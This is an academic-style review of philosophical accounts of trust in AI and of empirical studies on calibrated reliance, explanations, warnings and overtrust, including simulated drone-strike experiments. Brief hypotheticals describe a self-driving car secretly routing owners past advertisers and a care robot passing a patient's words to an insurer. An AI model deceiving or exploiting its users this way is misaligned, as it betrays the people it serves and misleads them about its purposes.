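Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò reach a similar view by describing how trust in a system builds up. Their account, published in 2020, starts with "simple trust". A person has this if they are willing to rely on a system for some goal, and plan to do so without deliberately gathering or processing more information about whether it can do the task. "Reflective trust" adds the belief that relying on the system in this way is justified. The fullest form, "paradigmatic trust", combines the two. The person no longer checks the system because earlier experience has shown that checking is unnecessary.

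In 2021 they applied this to medicine. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist software that marks suspicious areas on scans. At first the radiologist compares each mark with her own reading, asks colleagues about the software and keeps revising her opinion of it. At this stage she only relies on it. If she later stops revising her opinion and simply uses the marks, she trusts it.

This is close to Taddeo's idea of trust as delegation without supervision, but simple trust doesn't require a good record. A radiologist who stopped checking on her first day because she was behind schedule would have simple trust in the software but not reflective trust. The layers therefore help separate trust from good grounds for trust, which Nguyen's definition leaves open.

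Zanotti and colleagues ask whether relying on something without monitoring it is enough to count as trusting it. They think the answer depends on which theory of trust someone already holds, so examples like the radiologist won't change anyone's mind. A critic will say that she now relies on the software more heavily, and Ferrario and colleagues will say that this kind of reliance is trust.

### Trusting an appearance

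In a 2012 paper on trust in robots, Mark Coeckelbergh proposed what Zanotti and colleagues summarise as "virtual trust", which depends on a robot appearing trustworthy rather than on what goes on inside it. For example, if a care robot greets a patient by name, turns towards her when she speaks and remembers what she said yesterday, she might come to treat it much as she treats a good nurse, whether or not it has any concern for her.

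Viehoff quotes Ryan's answer that "quasi trust" of this kind is "actually misplaced trust". The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Coeckelbergh's proposal is about how people relate to robots and Ryan's answer is about whether robots deserve trust. But appearing trustworthy is a poor basis for a policy standard, because a manufacturer can improve a robot's appearance without improving anything else. If the care robot sent everything the patient said to an insurer, it would look just as trustworthy to her.

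### Obligations that come from a function

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp keep the idea that trustworthy things meet their obligations, but they derive those obligations from what a thing is for. Donati (2024) describes their proposal in detail in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. An AI system can get its function from its designer's intentions or from the reliable performance that keeps it useful. Either kind of function determines how the system ought to work. A system is maximally trustworthy if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet these obligations. Its actual trustworthiness depends on how close it comes to this, in both the range of obligations it meets and the strength of its disposition to meet them.

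Simion and Kelp complain that the usual lists of requirements for trustworthy AI don't explain why each item is there. On their account, a requirement applies to a system if meeting it is part of that system's job. Their best example is the requirement that a system explain its results. A credit-scoring program may need to do this, because an applicant who is refused a mortgage needs to know why. A diagnostic program may not need to, if its patients couldn't understand a complex medical explanation. The medical example is a little hasty, because a doctor might be able to use an explanation that a patient could not.

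Simion and Kelp's proposal also addresses whether a machine can have commitments, a question that arises from Katherine Hawley's account of trust. On their view, a machine can have something like a commitment without knowing that it does. But a functional "ought" is weaker than a moral one. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is defective, but it hasn't wronged anyone.

A worse problem is that designers can give a system a bad function. Suppose again that a self-driving car secretly takes longer routes past advertisers' shops. Its designers intended the detours, so by that measure the car meets its obligations when it misleads its owner. Simion and Kelp could appeal to the other source of functions and say that the car stays useful because it gets people where they want to go. But the advertising money may also help keep it on the market. To call the car untrustworthy, they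 would need a reason to put the owner's purposes ahead of the manufacturer's, and an account of how artefacts get their functions doesn't obviously supply one.

Donati objects that the proposal leaves out the moral side of people's dealings with AI. A driverless car may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, and Donati thinks its passengers trust it to decide in a morally sound way, not just to work properly. She places such systems somewhere between moral agents and bookshelves, and thinks it is wrong to treat them as either.

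The scale of the harm can't be the only thing that puts them there, since a landmine also kills people. Donati replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people trust the weapon itself, because Donati also says that developers must build ethical principles into such systems, and a critic would say that people are trusting the developers.

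### Giving a machine discretion

Philip Nickel's 2022 account of trust in medical AI is closer to the traditional ones. Nickel holds that to trust something is to be disposed to give it discretion over something of value, because one expects that it will perform and that it *ought* to. A hospital gives a program this kind of discretion when it lets the program decide which scans a doctor sees first. The hospital predicts that the program will put urgent cases at the top and holds that it is supposed to do so.

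This reply keeps Baier's link between trust and discretion. It also challenges the idea that only developers, hospitals and regulators have discretion, since nobody at the hospital chooses the order of the scans. The program has no motives, but people who think it ought to serve its purpose can still be trusting it rather than only predicting what it will do.

In Nickel's view, the expectation is directed at the program, but the blame goes to its designers if it fails. Viehoff doubts that expectation and blame can have different targets. If people feel betrayed by the engineer who designed their phone, they presumably trusted the engineer's skill and goodwill and only relied on the phone. Nickel's supporters could reply that people often expect one thing to perform and blame someone else when it doesn't. For example, visitors may trust a dog even though its owner may have to answer for what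 it does. This reply depends on whether a diagnostic program is more like the dog or the phone.

In *Misplaced trust and distrust*, Starke and Ienca adopt a version of Nickel's account but add that the user must have assessed the system. To show how trust in medical AI can go wrong, they distinguish cases by whether the system is trustworthy, whether the patient trusts or distrusts it, and whether the patient's reasons are good. Of the eight combinations, they regard only two as properly placed: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons.

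In their less obvious cases, a patient gets the right result by luck. One patient follows a good doctor's advice only because the doctor is a distant friend of her sister-in-law, and another follows a good program's advice only because the program is easy to use. Both get suitable treatment, but the same habits would lead them to follow a quack or a bad program. People can also distrust a bad system for a bad reason, such as a conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive.

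These cases explain why a trustworthy product isn't enough for well-placed trust. They don't refute the critics' view of machines, because Starke and Ienca start from a definition of trust that machines can satisfy. Someone who prefers to speak of reliance could use the same eight combinations.

### One word for two kinds of trust

Zanotti and colleagues accept that trust between people may require goodwill or moral obligations, but they deny that trust in AI has to follow the same model. They ask what people gain from having the notion of trustworthy AI, instead of choosing a theory of trust and testing AI against it.

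One reply draws on the EU guidelines, where technical robustness and safety are only one of seven requirements. On this view, the notion of trustworthiness lets people assess reliability and ethical qualities together. An example is software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, such systems have matched or outperformed human specialists. A high test score doesn't show that some systems have done significantly worse on darker skin, or that it is practically impossible to reconstruct how they reach a result, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

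Part of the example is still about reliability, because a program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. A test that included enough of these patients would show the problem. The questions about responsibility and human oversight are better evidence that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters.

Zanotti and colleagues conclude that trust between people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough. Both also have an ethical element and offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable. In their example of trust between people, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose, which makes the risk easier to accept. With AI, they think the assurance comes from fairness, transparency,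 respect for people's autonomy, and human oversight.

Jessie's obligation provides assurance by giving Jessie a reason to hold on. An algorithm's fairness doesn't give the algorithm a reason to do anything, and it can reassure a loan applicant only if someone competent has checked it, in which case the assurance comes mostly from the person who checked.

The common core also seems to cover too much. A vaccine could fit it, since the vaccine can be reliable, its makers can test and distribute it ethically, and the patient is vulnerable. Zanotti and colleagues want to avoid separate notions of trust for lifts and thermostats, so they point out that AI systems act with more autonomy than other artefacts and are often opaque. Autonomy and opacity are reasons to take special care with AI, but it is less clear why they should turn reliance into trust.

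They also consider the rival suggestion of keeping the word "reliance" and broadening its meaning to include ethics. They reject it partly because it might turn moral questions into design problems for engineers and so take responsibility away from people, but a list of features for trustworthy AI carries the same risk. They also say that reliance doesn't account for risk and vulnerability, although the customers in Baier's example of the poisoned shop are extremely vulnerable and rely on the shop without trusting anyone.

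A footnote in the paper mentions a more modest option, that talk of trustworthy AI could be a metaphor, which would be apt because AI systems share some features with trustworthy people. The critics' argument would then be much weaker, since nobody would be claiming that software is literally trustworthy. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites Zanotti's 2025 article, *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, among works that regard trust in AI as mistaken, misleading or even dangerous.

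### Trust in a network

In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) start from a tension in the EU's AI Act, which is meant to promote trustworthy AI even though, from a legal perspective, an instrument cannot have trust. Because the vocabulary is already established, they propose a different meaning for it. They extend trust to artefacts by analogy and treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations, in which people still play a fundamental part, rather than of the artefact alone.

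In a hospital's diagnostic service, for example, the network would include the program, the company that maintains it, the doctors who use it and the managers who decide when doctors may override it. If the managers punished doctors for disagreeing with the program, the service would become less trustworthy even though the software had not changed.

This is probably the easiest reply for critics to accept, because it doesn't require the program to have motives. Ryan already allows that people can trust an airline without trusting each of its parts. The remaining disagreement is whether the program shares in the network's trustworthiness, as the analogy suggests, or is just something that trustworthy people look after. A practical problem with the proposal is that a patient rarely knows everyone in the network, and a fault between two organisations can be harder to find than a fault in either.

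### What ordinary speakers accept

The replies so far all propose some definition of trust. In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, Ethan Landes, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett instead tested whether people who aren't philosophers find talk of trusting AI strange. Everett and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the preprint, report that participants said "I trust the AI" is a sensible and natural thing to say, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" are not. They describe the result in one sentence and give no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was.

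The result counts against the strictest version of the category-mistake charge. If talk of trusting software were as absurd as calling a number blue, competent speakers should notice something wrong with it, and apparently they don't. The result also counts against Hatherley's comparison between trusting AI and trusting the sun to rise, since people seem to treat AI differently from the moon.

However, the moon and the number five are easy comparisons because people don't normally give either of them a task, while "I trust the AI" suggests one, such as answering a question. Comparing AI with a ladder, a calculator and a guide dog would be more informative. If "I trust the ladder" sounded just as natural, people who say either sentence might only mean that they expect the thing to work.

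Everett and colleagues take the preprint to show that people think AI, like other social agents, can have good intentions. If they are right, the finding also gives some support to Ryan and other critics, who worry that talk of trust goes together with false beliefs about machines, because these participants may hold such beliefs. It would also be awkward for Nguyen's account, which is meant to explain trust in things that nobody thinks have intentions.

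People also define trust in different ways. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of concepts of trust among Africans, asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them, in a question that did not mention AI. A few gave definitions broad enough to include "human or machine", while 29 wrote only about people. One respondent defined trust as believing that a person is good and honest, or that a thing is safe and reliable. This gives the word two meanings, much as Zanotti and colleagues do.

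Usage can show that a sentence is meaningful, but not that it is true. English speakers once called whales fish and understood each other. The biologists who corrected them were making a claim about whales, not about English usage. A survey can establish that people use "trust" for software, and perhaps what they mean by it. They may be right if they mean that the software performs well, but the survey is no evidence that software cares about them, even if that is what they mean. Everett and colleagues likewise think trust in AI is psychologically real and worth studying, but allow that it may, strictly speaking, be a conceptual mistake.

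### Which concept of trust is worth having

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff instead asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, since people can alter their concepts, at least to some extent. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. Viehoff compares it to designing earphones, where the designers start with a list of requirements, build something, and revise the list if some requirements conflict or turn out not to matter.

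He takes his four requirements from what philosophers on both sides already expect of a theory of trust. He then compares a narrow concept of trust, which applies only to agents with capacities like a person's, with a broad one that also covers machines.

| What the concept must do | How the narrow concept does it | How the broad concept does it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trust from reliance | It picks out cases where being trusted can motivate the trustee | It picks out cases where the trustor has stopped checking |
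| Explain why trust is rational and how it supports cooperation | People respond to being counted on | People can settle on a plan and extend what they can do |
| Fit the feelings that follow when trust fails | Betrayal | A sudden reversal of what the trustor took for granted |
| Make sense of distrust | The trustor thinks someone has a commitment but won't rely on them to meet it | The trustor keeps questioning whether the person or thing will perform |

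Viehoff first supposes that everyone in a community uses the same concept of trust and knows which one it is. He then finds neither concept clearly better. The narrow concept better distinguishes between people, as with Kant's neighbours, while the broad one better distinguishes using a technology from building one's life around it.

The tie is least convincing in the third row. Viehoff argues that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people, since a teacher is only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online meeting. He therefore suggests that failures of trust have surprise in common. But Kant's neighbours would also have been surprised if he had overslept, and Baier used them as an example of reliance without trust. If surprise is enough, the broad concept meets this requirement largely by giving up the distinction between trust and reliance that the requirement was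 meant to preserve.

### The danger of mixing the two concepts

Real communities don't share one concept of trust, and Viehoff thinks this is the critics' main worry. He explains it using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a person's *manifest* concept, which they think they are applying, and their *operative* concept, which best fits what they actually do. At the school Haslanger's children attended, staff would probably have defined a parent as a biological mother or father, but in practice they used the word for whoever mainly looked after the child. With AI, people might apply "trust" to machines, as the broad concept allows, while still assuming the goodwill and responsibility that belong to the narrow one.

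Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, which found that people who think AI can be trustworthy are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. Critics want to remove the confusion by having people stop using "trust" for machines, but Viehoff adds that people could instead learn that the word implies less in that context.

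Deroy, a philosopher at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argues that applying the concept of trust to AI encourages people to treat it as more than a tool and to credit it with human-like capacities. If she is right, explaining the word "trust" in a new way may not remove its old associations. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt her argument. In its study of 954 people, describing AI products in human-like terms did not make people trust them more overall. But the study tested descriptions of products, and a label such as "trustworthy" might have a different effect. The label could also change whom people blame without changing how much they trust the product.

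### Losing the ability to distrust

Viehoff's main argument against the narrow concept of trust is that, under it, people can only decline to rely on machines, not distrust them. Viehoff thinks this is a serious loss. Large companies introduce technology that is hard to understand, their aims may differ from those of its users, and the users often have little choice about using it. People in that position benefit from being able to feel and express suspicion, anger and resentment. Viehoff grants that the associations of the word "trust" may be a real problem, since they could make some people gullible, but judges that being able to express distrust matters more at present.

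*Misplaced trust and distrust* describes a patient from an ethnic minority who distrusts a diagnostic program because she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations. Her distrust is more than a lack of reliance, since she also doesn't rely on programs she has never heard of. Saying that she relies on it to be wrong more often for people like her is more accurate, but still leaves out her complaint that it ought to have been better. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) also treats distrust of AI as useful, although it notes that philosophers disagree about whether people can trust artefacts at all.

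A critic can answer that the patient distrusts the developers. This seems right in her case, because they chose the data. The answer is harder to apply to someone who doesn't know who built a system, or who thinks the builders were honest and careful but still suspects the result. A critic would have to say that this person doubts the system's reliability, which may be all the person means. So people lose less under the narrow concept than Viehoff suggests, but they do have to identify a culprit before they can express distrust.

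But Viehoff doesn't fully weigh the risk that anger at a machine can replace anger at its owner. A rejected applicant who finds it satisfying to resent a hiring program may never ask which manager decided to use it. Viehoff accepts that such feelings may not fit their object but says they can still be useful. That depends on where people take their complaints, and he acknowledges that the effects of using one concept or the other are partly an empirical matter and hard to predict.

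Viehoff's other reason for keeping the word "trust" draws on what philosophers call therapeutic trust, which means trusting someone in order to make them more trustworthy, as when parents lend a teenager the family car. Software can't respond in this way, but its designers can when people say they trust or distrust a product, because this tells them that people expect more than a working tool. Viehoff warns that this approach is inappropriate where the risk is high, and that it requires a sound idea of how the message will change the design.

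This argument also counts against the broadest concepts of trust. If everyone used "trust" in Nguyen's sense, telling a company that they distrusted its product would mean only that they kept checking it, and would lose its moral force. Viehoff therefore sees some reason to favour a moderate account such as Nickel's, which allows trust in machines but keeps the expectation that they ought to serve their purpose, though he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. On Nickel's account, the designers are still to blame when a machine fails, so even this defence of trust in machines requires people to be accountable for them.

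## How well people's trust in AI matches what it deserves

Floridi and the EU guidelines judge AI by whether people can reasonably trust it, which makes sense only if people's trust can respond to how good a system is. Someone who trusts bad systems as readily as good ones isn't trusting reasonably, even if the system they're using happens to be good. Psychologists can study how trust responds to a system's quality without settling the philosophers' dispute over whether trust is the right standard for AI.

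### What researchers measure

Everett and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from three things that researchers measure in its users. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's assessment of the system, such as believing it is accurate or honest. Attitudinal trust is being willing to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain. Trusting behaviour is what the user does, such as following a recommendation or handing over a task. In the usual model, the system's real qualities influence the assessment, which leads to the attitude and then to the behaviour.

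People's trust in an AI system can differ from their reliance on it. A hiker may think a navigation app is excellent but refuse to rely on it in the mountains, where a mistake could be fatal. A bank clerk may distrust a fraud detector but follow it because the manager insists.

Questionnaires often mix assessments with attitudes. One widely used scale includes both "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity". Another covers whether the system will act in the user's best interest, which is close to what Annette Baier means by goodwill, and a third covers whether the developers are trustworthy. Two studies that report a rise in "trust" may therefore have measured different things, including some that philosophers want to distinguish.

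Behavioural measures of trust have problems too. In the trust game, a standard experiment in economics, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. Some researchers use an AI as the second player, but Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do.

People's stated trust in AI only moderately predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it. They also describe the opposite pattern in a cross-cultural study, where people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed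 their judgements about as much after advice from either.

What people write about their own trust is hard to interpret. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers for military decisions, some participants received ethical advice from a robot and others from a human. Participants advised by the robot often doubted that it understood morality, though some found its information useful. None of them mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so.

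### What surveys show

Surveys mostly measure attitudes. Everett and colleagues discuss three large collections of data:

| Data | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global survey | 48,340 people | Almost half were willing to trust AI overall; people trusted AI for health care more than generative AI or AI for managing staff |
| Survey on AI in different occupations | 10,000 people in 20 countries | People feared AI more when the abilities they expected it to have did not match those the job required |
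| Review of earlier research | More than 500 studies from 62 countries | On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia |

People in Spain and Malaysia can use many of the same AI systems, so differences in the software are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap. Some of the gap may come from how researchers chose their samples or how people in different countries use rating scales. Everett and colleagues also suggest that high trust in some countries may reflect confidence that the government will regulate AI well. That could make the gap partly reasonable, since the EU guidelines count the surrounding institutions among the things people trust. But the confidence would have to be justified, and a survey of attitudes can't show whether it is.

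Everett and colleagues also separate performance trust (confidence that a system is reliable and capable) from moral trust (confidence that it is ethical and sincere). In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, both predicted how much people trusted a system overall. Performance trust was the stronger predictor for Google Maps and moral trust for autonomous killer drones, so making a drone more accurate might do little to increase people's trust in it.

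Performance trust is easier to check than moral trust. For example, a navigation app's record shows whether people are right to trust its directions. According to Everett and colleagues, people can have moral trust in a system that is not a moral agent. But if Floridi is right that AI has no mental states, anyone who believes a chatbot is sincere is wrong, however well it behaves. Moral trust could still be well placed if it only means expecting a system to treat users fairly and not mislead them, which is testable.

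### Appropriate reliance

Many researchers now study whether people follow AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring this from behaviour alone. A person makes a decision unaided, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Researchers who know the right answers can calculate two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

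- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of times the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, divided by the number of times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of times the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice, divided by the number of times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

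Suppose a radiologist and a software program each judge whether 100 scans show cancer. Alone, she gets 70 right, and the software gets 80 right. They are both right on 60 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the software is right on 20 scans, and only she is right on the other 10. If she changes her mind only when they disagree, her final score depends on what she decides on those 30 scans.

| How she uses the software | Switches when she is wrong and it is right | Holds firm when she is right and it is wrong | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
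|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Always follows it | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Weighs its advice | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 81% |
| Weighs its advice after a sales demonstration | 18 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 81% |
| Follows it only when it is right | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Before the demonstration, the radiologist sides with the software in 19 of the 30 disagreements, and afterwards in 25. By that measure her trust has risen from 63% to 83%, but she is no more accurate, because she gains three right answers and loses three others. In *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The radiologist narrowly meets this standard, with 81% accuracy both before and after the demonstration. If she always followed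 the software, she would not meet it, because her accuracy would only equal the software's 80%.

The ratios leave out the scans on which she and the software agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that agreement doesn't clearly show reliance, since the person may have ignored the advice. But agreement can do harm if it makes her more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The ratios also treat all errors alike, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

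### Do explanations help?

Explaining an AI's advice does not always help people resist it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to an AI's advice in an experiment with 200 participants. *Explain To Decide* reports that the explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, which measures how well people resist wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to accept more correct advice than explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

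A better overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead, because if an AI is usually right, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right.

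Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants saw answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. One kind was a reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its final answer.

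| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

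Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Reasoning traces improved people's judgement, because they raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, and the difference was about four judgements in a hundred, which is small for groups of this size. The two-sided explanations do look best for avoiding errors, but participants who saw the traces judged just as many answers correctly overall.

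More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. Feeling that they understood an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether it was correct. That feeling may not have caused them to accept the answer, though, because they rated the trace after making their decision and may have thought better of a trace that supported it.

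The wider literature is similarly mixed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They found that interventions improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced doctors or engineers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise report that people often fail to tell right advice from wrong, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as researchers hoped. People may be able to learn to tell the difference, but the evidence shows that designers can't assume an explanation will teach them.

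### Warnings and overreliance

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings improve people's judgement about using chatbots for health information. All 500 participants, who were American, saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards about particular risks. The cards described the risks either in general terms or for health care, with or without an explanation of how language models produce them.

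The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. Cards about health care reduced it more than general ones did. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health information. Confidence averaged 3.97 in the group that saw only the notice and 3.85 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Everyone saw the same conversations, so the fall in trust did not come from any change in the chatbot. It may still have corrected excess trust, because among people who had seen only the notice, those who understood language models less trusted them more, and the cards had a larger effect on people with less knowledge. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but had no clear effect on what they preferred for emotional companionship. Zhou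 and colleagues did not test whether people then made better decisions. Confidence is a weak substitute for that test, because someone who has just learned about the risks may choose more wisely but feel less sure.

People can rely too much on AI without having a high opinion of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer or delegating a decision one should have kept. People may do this to save time or effort. In one of the paper's examples, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers may have thought the model was infallible, or they may not have checked.

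Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, counting a case as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of such cases grew between 2015 and 2025 as people used more AI, and they remained a substantial share of all incidents. Because the database covers only reported incidents, it can't show how often people rely too much on AI. Overreliance on language models is especially hard to measure because their answers can be partly right, and some questions, such as whether to end a relationship, may have no correct answer against which to calculate either of Schemmer's ratios.

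### Simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a robot could change people's minds when the stakes seemed high. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

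In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first choices were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 online participants reversed 67.3% of their choices when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Robots that looked or behaved more like people had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

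Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the advice did have more influence than it deserved. It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not check the robot's record, and on average they rated it as better at the task than themselves. If someone is right 70% of the time and a partner is right 90% of the time, it makes sense to give way whenever they disagree. The frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that the robot was not that good. Such a pair would disagree on about four of the 12 trials if their errors were independent, and the robot disagreed on six. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent without knowing its record.

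In UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), Holbrook recommends that people apply doubt consistently. That would have helped in the study, where the AI's advice was worthless. If the software were useful, doubting every recommendation equally would help people resist wrong advice but also lead them to reject more right advice.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to others. The study looked at responsibility as well as accuracy, and Everett and colleagues report that participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them. This gives some support to Ryan's worry about responsibility, but the study did not test the effect of labelling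 an AI "trustworthy".

Feeling less responsible can also be a reason to use AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person. This is probably not just because selfish people chose the AI, since generous people were more likely to involve it. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it. They may have valued being able to blame it, regardless of how good its advice was.

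These are simulations and games, with no real victims. Samotin (2026), of the United States Military Academy, notes that there is still little evidence on how armed forces actually interact with AI. A trained officer who knows a system's record and must answer for a strike might behave differently from a student in a laboratory.

### Why measured trust is a poor target

Suppose a government aims to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 50% to 60%. It could pay for better testing and require companies to fix what the tests find. It could also run an advertising campaign, or encourage companies to add persuasive explanations and remove alarming warnings. Any of these might raise the share, but only the testing and repairs would make AI more trustworthy. Officials under pressure to meet the target would have a reason to choose the cheapest.

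Trust can also fall for good reasons. If an investigation showed that a popular medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, the public ought to trust it less, and the government would miss its target for public trust because people had learned about the danger. The number of users is also a poor measure of trust, since people may use a system because their employer requires it or because they can blame it for mistakes. Everett and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat use as evidence of public trust.

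Labels for trustworthy AI can also lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels increased trust and people's intention to use a system, and in which certification raised trust beforehand but made people less vigilant. Lower vigilance is useful if the certified product is good enough to need less of it, but if the certifier has missed a fault, users are less likely to notice it.

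Surveys of trust are still useful. A hospital needs to know if its doctors refuse to use an accurate program or accept everything it suggests. But the trust figure has to be read alongside evidence about the program. The radiologist's trust, for example, rose by 20 points without making her more accurate.

### "Trustworthy, not trusted"

Floridi could reply that none of this counts against him, because his goal is trustworthiness, not trust. Everett and colleagues agree that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it, and Onora O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust supports the same view. Floridi's seven requirements are about how organisations build and use AI, so an organisation can't meet them by making customers feel confident.

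The experiments also give him another argument, that if people are bad at judging AI, this is a reason to improve the AI. In Palod's study, people who read one-sided arguments accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Because the researchers had deliberately made half of the answers wrong, about 44% of the answers these people accepted were wrong. If they accepted answers at the same rates but the model was right 95% of the time, they would accept 703 right answers and 29 wrong ones out of 1,000, and the wrong share would fall to about 4%. They would be no better at spotting errors, but much less of their trust would be misplaced.

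The reply works less well for the second step of Floridi's policy argument, about misuse, overuse and underuse. Whether people use a system too much or too little depends on what they believe about it and on other motives, such as saving effort. Floridi must therefore also assume that people will recognise trustworthy AI and use it well, and the experiments give only patchy support for that.

Floridi's standard also requires that people can *reasonably* trust AI, so the software must work well and users must have good reason to believe that it does. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, and a general warning doesn't help a patient identify which answer is wrong. Independent tests on cases like the patient's own would be better evidence. The "trust comparison index" that Floridi and his colleagues proposed in 2018 could provide that evidence if it reported such tests,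 but not if it averaged customers' opinions. Most patients couldn't repeat the tests, so they would also need some reason to trust whoever had carried them out.

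## Reliability as the standard

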